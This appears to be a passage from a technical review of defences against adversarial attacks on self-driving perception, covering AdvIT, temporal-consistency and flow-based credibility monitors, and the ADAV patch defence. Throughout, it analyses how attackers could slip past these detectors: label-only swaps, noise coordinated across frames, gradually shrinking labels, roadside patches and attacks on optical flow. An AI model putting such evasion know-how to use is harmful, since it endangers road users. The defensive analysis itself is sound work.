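The score drops when the pedestrian disappears, but not when only the label changes. If an attacker changed the label from pedestrian to traffic sign and left the box in place, the frame would get the same score as a clean one and pass the check. This is a serious gap for driving, because a car may plan for a pedestrian to step into the road but wouldn't plan for a sign to move.

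The invented truck passes for a different reason. The average covers only the boxes in the pseudo frame, so an extra box in the real frame adds no term to it. The extra box can't lower the score, and it raises the score only if it overlaps a pseudo-frame box better than the existing boxes do. An attack that makes a car brake for an obstacle that isn't there could therefore go unnoticed, as long as the real objects keep their boxes.

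Both gaps look easy to close. The program could count a match only when the classes agree, and also compare in the other direction, from the real frame to the pseudo frame. Stricter matching would presumably lower the scores of clean frames too, since a network may well switch between "car" and "truck" from one frame to the next even without an attack.

The box score has an advantage over mIoU because it weights every box equally, so a distant pedestrian counts as much as a bus. But in a busy street, averaging still dilutes the loss of one object. If the pseudo frame has 20 boxes with an average IoU of 0.85 and one of them disappears from the real frame, the score falls only to about 0.81.

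Small boxes also make the scores of clean frames vary more. A flow error of three pixels lowers the IoU to only 0.94 for a car 100 pixels wide, but to 0.54 for a pedestrian 10 pixels wide. A few distant pedestrians and a small flow error could therefore make a clean frame look attacked, or force the defender to choose a more lenient threshold.

### Ordinary attacks

Xiao and colleagues attacked segmentation with DAG and Houdini, and object detection with DAG. They limited the perturbation to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale because they considered anything larger perceptible. This limit presumably refers to a typical change per value, as in 2018. They gave each attack up to 1,000 iterations.

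The segmentation targets, which resembled some of those from the crop check, were 19 stripes, the text "ICCV 2019", and a map of shifted class numbers. The researchers recomputed the shifted map from each frame's clean output, so the false labels moved with the scene.

The segmentation results very probably come from driving video, because their 19 classes match those of Cityscapes and BDD100K. The detection attacks targeted either all objects or only people, which would suit almost any footage with people in it, so it is safer to read the detection figures as results for video in general than for road scenes. Xiao and colleagues also tested human pose estimation (98 to 100% AUC) and action recognition, which are not driving tasks.

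The table shows the AUC. "Attacked" means that the attacker had altered the earlier frames as well, each one separately.

| Task and target | Earlier frames | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, every attack and target | Clean or attacked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detection, all objects | Clean or attacked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detection, people only | Clean | 99% | 100% | 100% |
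| Detection, people only | Attacked | 97% | 98% | 100% |

The perfect segmentation result is unsurprising when the earlier frames are clean. The network labels the pseudo frame roughly correctly but labels the real frame as stripes or giant letters. The two maps have almost nothing in common, so even a crude comparison would distinguish this pair from two maps of the same street.

The rows with attacked earlier frames are more informative, because their pseudo frames are built from pixels that carry the attacker's noise. The shifted class numbers are a particularly good test. If the attacker used the same shift for every frame and the noise had survived warping, the network would have given the pseudo frame the same false labels as the real frame, and the detector would have missed the attack. The AUC of 100% suggests that the noise mostly did not survive.

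Warping weakens fine noise because objects rarely move by a whole number of pixels. If the flow is 2.5 pixels, the program fills each position with the average of two neighbouring pixels. If the attacker raised one by 8 steps and lowered the other by 8, the changes cancel. The outline of a car extends over many pixels, so averaging barely changes it.

A car waiting at a red light seems to be a harder case. Nothing in the scene moves, so the flow is close to zero and warping copies most pixels, along with their noise, to the same positions. Only the random displacements from step 3 would disturb the attacker's pattern.

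The attack on people must have removed or displaced boxes for AdvIT to detect it with such a high AUC, because the box score ignores labels and extra boxes can't lower it. An attack that only changed the labels on people would have been much harder for AdvIT to detect.

### Stronger noise

Xiao and colleagues repeated the tests with limits of 2, 16 and 32 steps. For segmentation the AUC stayed at 100%, but for object detection it fell as the noise grew stronger:

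| Earlier frames used | Limit of 2 | Limit of 16 | Limit of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.15% |

The researchers describe this as a slight decrease and say that the method remains effective when it combines several earlier frames. That assessment is too favorable for a detector used in a car. If the scores of clean and attacked frames follow bell curves of the same width, a detector that flags 1% of clean frames (more than a thousand an hour) would catch only about half of the attacked frames at an AUC of 95%, and about one in six at 83.5%.

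Xiao and colleagues claim in their abstract that AdvIT's detection rate is above 95%. They probably mean the AUC, which they call the "detection rate" elsewhere in the paper. The claim doesn't hold for the strongest noise in the table when AdvIT uses one or three earlier frames.

Nakka and Salzmann found the opposite effect for the crop check, where strong noise gave the attack away. One possible explanation is that the attacker also altered the earlier frames here. Stronger noise might then survive warping more often, so the pseudo frame would show the same error as the real one. The numbers fit this explanation reasonably well. In the test on people with attacked earlier frames, the AUC for k = 1 at the usual limit of 8 was 97%, which lies between the 98.3% and 88.3% in the table. The 100% for attacks on all objects would not fit into the series.

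Damage to the flow is a less convincing explanation. Strong noise in the current frame could mislead the flow estimator, but a badly warped pseudo frame should agree less with the real frame, which would make the attack easier to detect.

The decline matters most for attacks that don't try to be faint. Someone who adds noise to a video stream and doesn't want people to notice would have little use for a limit of 32, but a printed patch is visible anyway, so it has no such limit.

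### How good the pseudo frames have to be

Xiao and colleagues found that the error in the pseudo frames made little difference to how well AdvIT worked, which suggests that the method does not depend heavily on accurate flow. They measured this error as the root mean square difference from the real frames over all pixel values. For segmentation, it was 0.045 with one earlier frame and 0.059 with five. For object detection, it rose from 0.069 to 0.104.

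Pixel values probably run from 0 to 1. If so, an error of 0.045 means the pseudo frames differed from the real frames by about 11 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than the attacker was allowed to change. The network's output still stayed stable enough for the check to work, presumably because warping errors, like the shuffled perturbations of Xie and colleagues, are not tuned to mislead the network.

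The error was also nearly the same whether the earlier frames were clean or attacked. Noise near the limit of 8 in those frames should have raised the segmentation error from 0.045 to about 0.055. The absence of that increase suggests either that the attacks were much fainter than the limit allowed, with a typical change of no more than about two steps, or that warping smoothed most of the noise away.

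In another test, the researchers made the flow worse by increasing the random displacements. The segmentation error was 0.088 with a standard deviation of 0.02 and 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The AUC was 100% both times. The researchers don't state the unit of the standard deviation, but it is probably larger than a pixel, because moving pixels by a fiftieth of their width would hardly change a picture.

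An error of 0.16 is about 41 steps out of 255, which degrades the picture badly, and the network must have mislabelled a good part of it. The detector still worked only because the attacks were so crude. Degraded pseudo frames also lower the agreement on clean video, so the threshold has to be set lower. Agreement still falls far below such a threshold when an attack produces a map of stripes, but it probably wouldn't if the attack only removed one car.

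Nakka and Salzmann's local attacks, which relabel only the road users, would have tested this, but AdvIT was not among the detectors they compared. In principle, AdvIT has an advantage over the crop check here, since two crops of an attacked frame may agree on the false label, while a pseudo frame made from clean frames should still show the car. However, an average over the whole picture might not reveal the disagreement between the attacked frame and the pseudo frame. Comparing them region by region might work better.

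### The adaptive attack

An attacker who knows about AdvIT has to mislead the network on the real frame and on the pseudo frames at the same time. Xiao and colleagues wrote this down as a quantity for the attacker to minimize:

ℓ(g(X_t + E), Y) + (1/N) Σ_z Σ_i ℓ(g(warp(R(X_{t−i}, X_t + E) + α_z, X_{t−i})), Y)

E is the perturbation, g is the perception network, Y is the output the attacker wants, and ℓ is the error that the basic attack (DAG or Houdini) minimizes. The first term is the ordinary attack on the current frame. The second term covers the pseudo frames, where i ranges over the k earlier frames and z over N draws of the random noise. The published formula omits g from the second term. This is presumably a mistake, because ℓ has to compare a network output with Y.

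The attacker can't know which random displacements the detector will draw, so each step of the attack averages the error over 30 draws. This technique, called expectation over transformation, favours perturbations that work for most draws. With k = 5, each step runs the perception network 151 times, compared with once for an ordinary attack. The attacker also has to calculate how small changes in the current frame alter the estimated flow. This is possible because the flow estimator, FlowNet 2.0, is differentiable, so the calculation can run backwards through it.

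According to Xiao and colleagues, the detection rate "stays almost the same" under this attack.

The setup favors the attacker in some respects, because the attacker knows the perception network and the flow estimator and has the earlier frames. To use the attack on a moving car, the attacker would have to compute it within a thirtieth of a second for each new frame, or know in advance what the camera will see.

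### Why the current frame has so little leverage

The result makes sense because all of a pseudo frame's pixels come from earlier frames. An attacker who alters only the current frame can't put noise into the pseudo frame and can affect it only by changing the optical flow, which determines where those pixels go.

In the earlier warping example, a car in a row of eight pixels moves from pixels 3 and 4 to pixels 5 and 6. To fill pixels 5 and 6 of the pseudo frame, the program should copy the car from two pixels to the left. If the attacker could change the estimated flow there from 2 pixels to 4, the program would copy road from pixels 1 and 2 instead. The car would then be missing from its new position in the pseudo frame, and if the network also failed to detect it in the real frame, its outputs for the two frames would seem consistent.

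For a car 200 pixels wide, this takes a flow error of at least 100 pixels at the car's centre, because the nearest road to either side is that far away. The errors also have to be coordinated over the car's whole surface, and the attacker needs similar errors for each of the k earlier frames. A pedestrian 10 pixels wide is a much easier target, since errors of 5 to 10 pixels would be enough.

A carefully chosen pattern of small displacements might also mislead the network without removing the car, because shifting an edge by a fraction of a pixel changes the pixel values along it, much as added noise does. The random displacements should help most against such finely tuned patterns, because they scramble them, but they would do little against a large, coordinated error.

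A whole-frame target makes the attack nearly impossible, because rearranged pixels from earlier frames would have to make the network output stripes or the text "ICCV 2019" for a street scene. An attack that fails at this might still hide one distant pedestrian. The formula is also stricter than the detector's check, as in the adaptive attack on the crop check. It pushes the output for every pseudo frame towards the attacker's target, but to pass the check, the outputs for the pseudo frames and the real frame only need to agree within the threshold.

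The flow estimator is not very secure. *Attacking Optical Flow*, published in 2019, the same year as AdvIT, shows that patches optimized to reverse the direction of the estimated flow can disturb it far from the patches themselves in encoder-decoder networks such as FlowNet. These networks compress the two frames into a compact description and then expand it into a flow map. Pyramid networks, which refine the flow from coarse to fine, and classical methods without neural networks were much less affected.

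Reversing the optical flow spoils AdvIT's pseudo frame, which should then disagree with the real frame and trigger detection. To avoid detection, an attacker needs a particular wrong flow, which is harder to produce than an arbitrary one.

### Switching to another flow estimator

A defender could also keep the choice of flow estimator secret, or change it from time to time. Xiao and colleagues tested whether a perturbation designed for one estimator also works against others and report that this is hard to achieve.

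That finding may depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation. The attacks in *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* include a "consistency term" meant to keep the flow of non-targeted objects unchanged. In experiments on five leading flow methods, adding this term made the attacks do more damage to the flow of targeted objects and transfer much better to estimators the attacker had no access to. It also made them harder to detect and more effective against a system that estimates time to collision.

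These attacks targeted only the flow, so they don't show that anyone can deceive a perception network and AdvIT together through an unknown estimator. But such an attacker would need a wrong flow for one car and a normal flow everywhere else, and these attacks come close to that. The 2019 transfer result is therefore less reassuring today than it may have seemed then.

### When the earlier frames are not clean

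The argument about leverage covers an attacker who alters only the current frame. But in a continuing attack, with k = 5 and 30 frames a second, all five earlier frames contain the attacker's noise after a sixth of a second. Almost every frame of an attack that lasts a few seconds therefore falls into the "attacked" rows of the results table.

In those rows, the attacker chooses the noise for each frame independently. An attacker with access to the video stream could instead coordinate the noise across frames so that it still works after warping. The adaptive formula doesn't cover this attack because the perturbation E appears only in the current frame. An attacker who also controls earlier frames can put altered pixels directly into the pseudo frames, rather than having to influence them through the optical flow.

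A printed patch has a similar effect and requires no access to the software. It is part of the scene, so it appears in every frame, and accurate flow moves it to the right place in the pseudo frame. The argument also doesn't cover interference with the camera that lasts for many frames.

An alarm in the first few frames may still be useful, since at least one earlier frame is clean. A system could store the last trusted frame and keep comparing new frames with it, but the flow becomes less reliable as the car drives on, and after a second or two much of the old view is gone.

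### Later assessments by other researchers

Other groups have discussed AdvIT mainly in the context of action recognition, where a network assigns a label such as "playing the guitar" to a whole clip. Their results don't apply directly to driving, but they are relevant to the question of coordinated frames.

Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, used AdvIT as one of the baselines for their own defence on two collections of short clips, UCF-101 and HMDB-51. They credit it as the first defence made specifically for video, and note that it needs neither examples of attacks nor any retraining of the network it protects. They also say that it is less effective against attacks that keep the video coherent over time, such as U3D and StyleFool, as one would expect from the way AdvIT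 works. Their comparison can't show how large this weakness is, because they have a rival method and are comparing a detector that only flags attacks with a defence that repairs the video.

Thakur and Li's *PAT* lists AdvIT with an AUC of 97% on UCF-101 against a sparse attack, which alters only some of the frames, and lists its own detector at 97.6%. For an attack on all frames, it gives 94.1% for its own detector and no figure for AdvIT. Xiao and colleagues used the same sparse attack in their action recognition test, so the 97% may be their result rather than an independent measurement.

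Thakur and Li's method doesn't use optical flow. It averages the frames before and after the current one and subtracts the current frame, which removes most of the static background and makes the noise easier to see. A small network, trained on random noise rather than real attacks, then classifies the difference image. The method has to wait for the next frame. Subtraction also works best on short clips with a mostly fixed background. In video from a moving car, nearly everything changes between frames, so the difference image would be full of edges unrelated to an attack.

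*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) points out that AdvIT detects an attack but doesn't restore the correct output. The paper also describes a similar detector by Jia and colleagues that reconstructs the altered frames from clean neighbours, although they evaluated it only against attackers without access to the network's internals. AdvIT could support a simple repair of this kind with the pseudo frame it already builds. As long as the earlier frames are clean, the network's labels for the pseudo frame estimate the correct labels for the current frame, and a car could briefly use them instead of the suspect ones.

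## Warping the previous output instead of the previous image

AdvIT warps earlier images and runs the perception network on the results. A monitor can instead warp the labels or boxes the network produced for the previous frame and compare them with the network's output for the current one. The monitor still has to compute the optical flow, but the network runs only once per frame.

Two driving monitors use this idea. One computes a consistency score for segmentation, and the other computes a credibility score for pedestrian boxes. Researchers designed both to find ordinary perception faults, such as a pedestrian who flickers in and out of the output, rather than attacks. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes related monitors for object detection, including one that checks whether an object keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames.

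### A consistency score for segmentation

The score comes from Varghese, Bayzidi and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving*. They compute it in three steps:

p_{t−1→t} = p + u_t

ŷ_t = nearest(y_{t−1}, p_{t−1→t})

TC_t = mIoU(y_t, ŷ_t)

In this formula, p holds the pixel positions, u_t is the flow between the two frames, y_{t−1} and y_t are the network's label maps, and ŷ_t is the label map predicted by warping. The shifted positions rarely fall on whole pixels, so the program takes the label of the nearest pixel. It can't average labels as it would colours, because a value halfway between class 1 and class 3 doesn't mean class 2. mTC is the mean of TC_t over a video.

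Varghese and colleagues tested five segmentation networks on three unlabelled Cityscapes videos and on one video from CamVid, an older collection of road scenes. The mTC ranged from 66 to 79% on Cityscapes and from 71 to 88% on CamVid.

They then measured how well the score follows the network's accuracy from frame to frame. The correlation (1 would be a perfect linear relationship) was 0.72 to 0.97 on CamVid and 0.54 to 0.95 on Cityscapes. The CamVid result is more trustworthy because it uses human annotation, but it comes from a single clip of 101 frames, less than seven seconds long. The Cityscapes videos have no annotation, so the researchers instead used the output of HRNetv2, the most accurate of the five networks.

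These correlations describe one network over time, so they don't mean that a more consistent network is more accurate than a less consistent one. On CamVid, ICNet and DeepLabv3+ had nearly the same accuracy (57.1 and 57.0), but their mTC was 70.5% and 80.6%.

Temporal consistency and accuracy can even move in opposite directions. In *An Unsupervised Temporal Consistency (TC) Loss*, Varghese, Gujamagadi and colleagues (2021) trained networks to raise a smooth version of the same score. The mTC of DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes video rose from 65.1% to 67.9%, while its accuracy on still images fell from 69.1% to 62.2%. On synthetic video, both improved.

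The 2020 paper proposes using TC_t as an "observer" that runs alongside the car's perception system, but it gives no alarm threshold, recall or false positive rate for this use. In one stretch of Cityscapes video, which the paper chose because the outputs are visibly unstable, the scores of individual frames range from 0.39 to 0.77 without any attack. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging the worst of these frames would also miss a good deal of tampering.

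The threshold would also depend on the flow estimator. Varghese and colleagues call their metric fairly independent of the estimator, and on Cityscapes the choice among four estimators changed a network's mTC by at most 7 points. But on CamVid, it changed mTC by 9 to 16 points.

### Hidden and newly visible pixels

The formula for TC_t has no mask for pixels that become hidden or newly visible, so even a perfect network can lose points. In the earlier row of eight pixels, the car moves from pixels 3 and 4 to pixels 5 and 6. Suppose the program fills each current pixel by looking up where it came from. The road at pixels 3 and 4 hasn't moved, so the program copies the old label from the same place, which is "car":

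| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels | R | R | C | C | C | C | R | R |
| Current labels | R | R | R | R | C | C | R | R |

The IoU is 4/6 for road and 2/4 for car, so the score is 0.58 even though the network made no mistake. Without pixels 3 and 4, the score would be 1.

In a real frame, the effect is small for large objects. A car 100 pixels wide that moves 2 pixels against the background still has an IoU of about 0.98. But the IoU is only 0.5 for a pole 4 pixels wide that moves 4 pixels, and poles count as much as cars in the mIoU.

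Zhang, Borse and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation*, measured the total loss by warping human annotations instead of a network's output. On MIT DriveSeg, a driving video with every frame annotated, the score averaged 0.868, with a standard deviation of 0.063, when it should have been close to 1. They attribute the shortfall to occlusion, objects leaving the picture and errors in the flow. If the scores follow a bell curve, 1% of perfectly labelled frames would score below about 0.72.

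A monitor could leave out the doubtful pixels, for example by computing the flow in both directions and dropping pixels where the two results don't cancel out. The flow method Varghese and colleagues used for their main results includes this test, but their score doesn't use it to exclude pixels.

Another way is to use a mask that Liu and colleagues developed for training and Varghese and colleagues describe in their 2021 paper. It weights each pixel by exp(−d), where d is the colour difference between the two frames at that pixel. This seems risky because an attacker controls the colours. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, faint noise of 8 steps out of 255 leaves a weight of 0.91. A patch that suddenly appears in strongly contrasting colours could push the weight down to 0.05, so the monitor would give almost no weight to the labels under the patch, though it would still count labels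 elsewhere in the picture.

Instead of matching pixels exactly, Zhang and colleagues find the most similar pixel anywhere in the other frame, using the internal features of a network trained on general photographs. They then find the most similar pixel with the same label and compare the two similarities. A newly visible piece of road can match any other piece of road, so it doesn't need an exact counterpart in the other frame. DriveSeg's human annotations scored 0.985 with this method. The researchers didn't test it on attacked frames, where an attacker might have to mislead the feature network as well.

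### A pedestrian box moved by the flow

Boxes are easier to warp than label maps. Suppose the network found a pedestrian in the previous frame in a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the median flow inside the box is 6 pixels to the right. The monitor moves the box by that amount and compares it with the current detection:

| Box | Left edge | Right edge | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous frame | 600 | 640 | 300 | 400 |
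| Moved by the flow | 606 | 646 | 300 | 400 |
| Current detection | 608 | 648 | 302 | 402 |

The moved box and the current detection share 38 × 98 = 3,724 pixels and together cover 4,276, so their IoU is 0.87. Without the flow, the IoU would be 0.64. If the network finds no pedestrian in the current frame, the moved box has no match and its score is 0.

A score of 0 could mean an attack, an ordinary detection failure, or a pedestrian who has just walked behind a van. The monitor needs more information than the bounding box to distinguish the hidden pedestrian from the other two cases.

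### A credibility score for pedestrians

Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024), in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, look at the motion inside the box. Their score, c-flow, doesn't warp the box or measure its IoU. It tests whether the flow inside the box changes smoothly over several frames:

1. Take the median horizontal flow inside the pedestrian's box for the current frame and each of the five before it.
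2. Fit a straight line through these values and add up the deviations from it. The sum is ε.
3. Measure Δd, the change in the length of the box's diagonal since the previous frame.
4. Normalize both numbers and compute c-flow = sigmoid(Δd/ε), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The score should be near 1 for a correctly detected pedestrian and near 0 for a missed one. The researchers had noticed that sudden changes in the flow often happen when the detector loses a pedestrian, for example because something blocks the view.

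If the current box is missing, the monitor estimates its position by extending the path of the upper left corner from earlier detections, and keeps the last width and height. In the example above, a corner that had moved steadily by 6 pixels per frame would give the same box as the flow did. The monitor needs at least two detections in the last five frames, so it can't check a pedestrian who has just come into view.

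There is no mask for hidden pixels here either, but the median gives some protection. If a van covers a third of the box, most of the pixels still belong to the pedestrian and the median barely changes. Once the van covers more than half, the median switches to the van's motion. If the flow is 6 pixels for five frames and drops to 1 in the sixth, the absolute deviations from the fitted line add up to about 7.1, compared with 0 for steady motion.

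Deviations from a fitted line of this kind always sum to zero if their signs are kept, so the researchers presumably dropped the signs. Another gap in the published formula is that a large ε brings Δd/ε close to 0, and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, not 0. A guessed box also has the same size as the last one, so Δd is 0 and the score would be 0.5 regardless of the flow. The results must therefore depend heavily on the normalization, which the paper doesn't specify.

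Lyssenko and colleagues tested the score on 142 pedestrian tracks from Argoverse 1.1, a driving video dataset, using a RetinaNet detector and the RAFT optical flow network. For pedestrians less than two seconds from a possible collision, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 94 to 100% of the missed detections and at most 2% of the correct ones. A threshold of 0.1 flagged 88% of the missed detections and at most 1% of the correct ones.

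These are good results for finding difficult cases in recorded data. In a car's warning system running at 30 frames a second, a 2% false alarm rate would mean a false alarm roughly every two seconds for each nearby pedestrian. In a sample of 35 correct detections with low scores, 9 involved occlusion, 12 involved a distant pedestrian with little visible motion, and 14 involved an inaccurate box.

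The main results also use annotated boxes wherever the detector missed the pedestrian, and a car has no such annotations. With guessed boxes, the score still identified about 97% of the missed detections that it had identified with annotated ones. This test included only pedestrians who were still there, so it doesn't establish how often the monitor would raise an alarm about someone who had walked out of view.

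### What this means for attacked frames

Neither paper reports a test on adversarial frames, and neither does the paper on the 2021 training method. *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* (Varghese, Roß and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent variant, which wasn't tested on them either. It applies the same mTC to transformer networks on Cityscapes and BDD100K, where four ordinary networks scored 71 to 86%.

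The closest experiment uses warping to correct the network's output and does not flag attacks. Sämann, Amende and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Semantic Video Segmentation through Confidence based Feature Map Warping*, warp the network's internal features from earlier frames and combine them with the current ones according to confidence. On test images that included adversarial examples, this clearly outperformed the unmodified network, which suggests that warped information from earlier frames can remain useful during an attack.

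By its formula, TC_t should fall far below even the 0.39 of the unstable clean frames if the previous frame is clean and the current output becomes a cartoon or a set of stripes, much as the agreement did in AdvIT.

TC_t would probably miss an attack that removes a single road user. In the earlier example with ten classes, relabelling one car as road lowered the mIoU by only about 0.02. The scores of perfectly labelled frames in Zhang and colleagues' test typically varied by three times as much.

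The detection figures for c-flow are even harder to transfer. c-flow detects irregular motion because ordinary failures often come with it. But an attacker can make the detector miss a pedestrian who is walking steadily in full view. Unless the attack also disturbs the flow, the motion inside the guessed box stays smooth and the score may stay high, which by the paper's convention doesn't indicate a miss. The simpler IoU check from the worked example would at least detect that the box had disappeared.

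### When the previous frame was wrong

Output warping carries over every labelling error from the previous frame. If the network labelled a car as road in that frame but labels it correctly in the current one, the monitor raises a false alarm. If the network repeats the mistake, the labels match and the monitor raises no alarm. AdvIT runs the network on an image warped from the previous one, so the network may correct its earlier mistake.

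Whether the detector warps the previous output or the previous image matters most when the attacker altered the previous frame too. Warping an image tends to weaken fine noise, but warping a label map doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose an attacker makes the network output the same 19 vertical stripes for every frame, each about 108 pixels wide in a Cityscapes frame. With a flow of 5 pixels, the warped stripes and the current ones still have an IoU of about 0.91, so the attacked video would look more consistent than most clean video.

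An output-warping monitor would therefore detect this attack only in its first frame, and perhaps again when it ends. A rule that requires several alarms in a row would miss it. AdvIT, which can use several earlier frames, would have a few more chances to detect it. An untargeted attack would be easier to catch if it caused different errors in every frame, because each output would keep differing from the warped previous one.

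An attacker could avoid even the first alarm by shrinking a car's label region by 10% per frame. The car's IoU would stay at about 0.9 in each comparison, but after 30 frames, or one second, only 4% of the region would be left. A patch in the scene can also affect every frame, as *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) points out for patches that make a detector miss objects. If the pedestrian was already missing from the previous output, that output has no pedestrian box to warp into the current frame.

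Newer networks may separate the frames even less. The 2026 method of Varghese and colleagues mixes features from the two previous frames into the current one. This raised the mTC of one small network on BDD100K from 71.4% to 80.6% but hardly changed its accuracy. A steadier output would allow a stricter threshold on clean video, but features from an attacked frame would also influence the next two outputs and could give them the same error.

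Output warping has one advantage over image warping if only the current frame is attacked. The warped label map doesn't pass through the network again, so finely tuned flow errors can't mislead the network a second time and can only move the edges of the labels slightly.

### Turns and scene cuts

A car turning at a junction might rotate by 30 degrees a second. At the Cityscapes rate of 17 frames a second, the picture from a camera with a 50-degree field of view then shifts by about 72 pixels of its 2,048-pixel width between frames. A strip that wide at one edge has no counterpart in the previous frame, and the flow estimator has to find much larger displacements than on a straight road. This affects warping the previous output as well as warping the previous image. A higher frame rate helps because the picture shifts less between frames.

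The start of a turn is a bigger problem for c-flow than a steady turn. The fitted line can follow a constant or evenly changing flow, but when the car starts to turn, the flow jumps in every box at once. Several correctly detected pedestrians could then get low scores in the same frame.

A live camera feed shouldn't contain a scene cut, a switch to a completely different view, unless the system loses many frames or an attacker substitutes another video. After a cut, the flow connects unrelated pixels, and the warped output has little in common with the new scene. TC_t would fall for one frame and recover at the next, when both frames come from the new view. An attacker who substitutes a clean recording of another street would therefore trigger only one alarm, and every later comparison would look normal.

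## Comparing object detections without optical flow: two tests on driving video

Optical flow lets a monitor account for motion before it compares two frames, but it takes extra computing and adds another component that can fail. Two detectors for tampered object detections do not use optical flow. ADAV compares the network's current output with its output from half a second earlier. The weighted-average-precision detector compares the network's output for a frame with its output for a simplified copy of that frame, and raises an alarm only if the mismatch lasts for several frames.

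### ADAV: the same network, half a second apart

Jaden Mu presented ADAV (Adversarial Defense for Autonomous Vehicles) in 2024 in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*. It targets patches that lower the network's confidence in every box until few or none remain in the output. For each frame, ADAV goes through these steps:

1. Run YOLOv5s, a small and fast object detection network, on the frame.
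2. Compute the mean squared error (the average of the squared differences) between this output and the stored output from half a second earlier.
3. If the error is below a threshold, accept the output.
4. If it is above the threshold, look for the pixels most responsible for the difference, cover them with a neutral colour and run the network again.
5. Store the accepted or repaired output as a reference for later frames.

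A mean squared error can only be computed between two lists of equal length, but the number of detected objects changes from frame to frame. Mu presumably compares the raw outputs, before the program discards weak and duplicate boxes. YOLOv5s divides the picture into three grids, with 80, 40 and 20 cells along each side, and predicts three boxes per cell. This always gives 25,200 candidates, each tied to a fixed place in the picture.

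The mean error was 25.5 between two clean frames and 46.9 when one of them contained a patch, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 4.7. Confidence values normally run from 0 to 1, so errors this large must come mainly from the positions and sizes of the candidate boxes, which YOLOv5 gives in pixels. ADAV therefore seems to respond less to the lost confidence than to the changes a patch causes in thousands of boxes, most of which would never have reached the final output.

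### The queue of cleaned outputs

An output-warping monitor may raise an alarm only when an attack begins, and ADAV's queue is meant to prevent this. The queue holds the outputs of the last half second, or 15 frames at 30 frames a second. When ADAV flags a frame, it stores the output for the masked image instead of the output for the original image. It then checks later frames against repaired outputs, so the alarm can continue for as long as the patch is in view.

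Mu assumes that the first half second of video is clean, or that another defence has cleaned it. The test met this condition because every patch appeared at least one second into the video. A patch already in view when monitoring begins could enter the queue as part of a normal scene.

Every later decision also affects the queue, because if ADAV misses an attacked frame, it stores the wrong output there. That output can then hide the attack in the comparison half a second later. A roadside patch could cause this more easily than a patch that appears suddenly, because it looks small in the distance and gradually larger as the car approaches.

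### Finding and covering the patch

To find the patch, ADAV calculates the gradient of the error between the two outputs, which measures how strongly each pixel affects that error. Attackers use the same kind of gradient to design their noise. Mu uses a variant called guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network and gives a cleaner map of each pixel's effect.

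ADAV adds up the gradients in overlapping squares of 20 by 20 pixels, spaced 5 pixels apart. The sum for each square is its suspicion score. ADAV masks every square whose score exceeds

n = median + λ × interquartile range

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the scores, and λ is a constant that Mu tuned by experiment. If the median were 10, the interquartile range 4 and λ 5, ADAV would mask every square with a score above 30. A change in lighting affects the whole picture, so it should produce few outliers. Small squares can follow the outline of an irregular patch, and they hide little of the picture if ADAV masks the wrong place.

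### Detection results

Mu tested ADAV on 100 randomly chosen BDD100K videos, each in its original form and with a digitally inserted patch, for a total of 240,000 frames. The patch drifted between random points in the picture while its size varied smoothly between 0.2 and 2 times its training size.

| Patch scale | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
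| Below 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Mu gives no false positive rate, but the reported recall and precision allow an estimate. If a test contains 100 attacked and 100 clean frames, a recall of 0.95 means 95 correct alarms. At a precision of 83%, there are about 114 alarms, so about 19 are false. The false positive rate is therefore about 19%. The reported accuracy supports the assumption of balanced classes, since 95 attacked and 81 clean frames correctly classified out of 200 gives 0.88. The results for small patches imply a similar rate, which is expected because the false positive rate is measured only on clean frames, which have no patch.

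This is much worse than the average errors suggest. If the errors were normally distributed with the reported means and standard deviations, a threshold that caught 95% of the attacked frames would flag fewer than 2% of the clean ones. A more sensitive threshold can't fully explain the difference, because it would also raise recall to nearly 100%. Perhaps some clean frames have unusually large errors, for example in turns, or perhaps badly repaired outputs in the queue distort later comparisons.

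The patches with high recall were also very large. At training size, a patch measured 200 by 200 pixels and covered 9.8% of the network's input. If scale refers to patch width, patches at scales above 0.8 covered about 6 to 39% of the input.

A roadside patch can be much smaller. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) simulated a patch on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk. The patch filled only 5 to 7% of the image's width at ten metres from the crosswalk, where the car had to decide whether to brake. This size corresponds to the smallest patches in Mu's test, where ADAV missed about half of the attacked frames below a scale of 0.8.

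The bus shelter patch still led the simulated driving systems to recommend the unsafe action in 68 to 73% of the sampled frames. These systems were vision-language models, which describe the scene and the next action in words, so a patch of this size might not fool YOLOv5s. But in this scenario and a similar one on a highway, failures lasted six to eight samples on average, with samples taken half a second apart. If a patch fooled YOLOv5s for that long, ADAV would have to rely on repaired outputs for most of the attack.

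### How well the repair works

The usual accuracy measure for object detection is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its overlap (IoU) with an annotated box reaches a threshold, here 0.5. mAP combines precision and recall over all confidence levels, then averages the result over classes.

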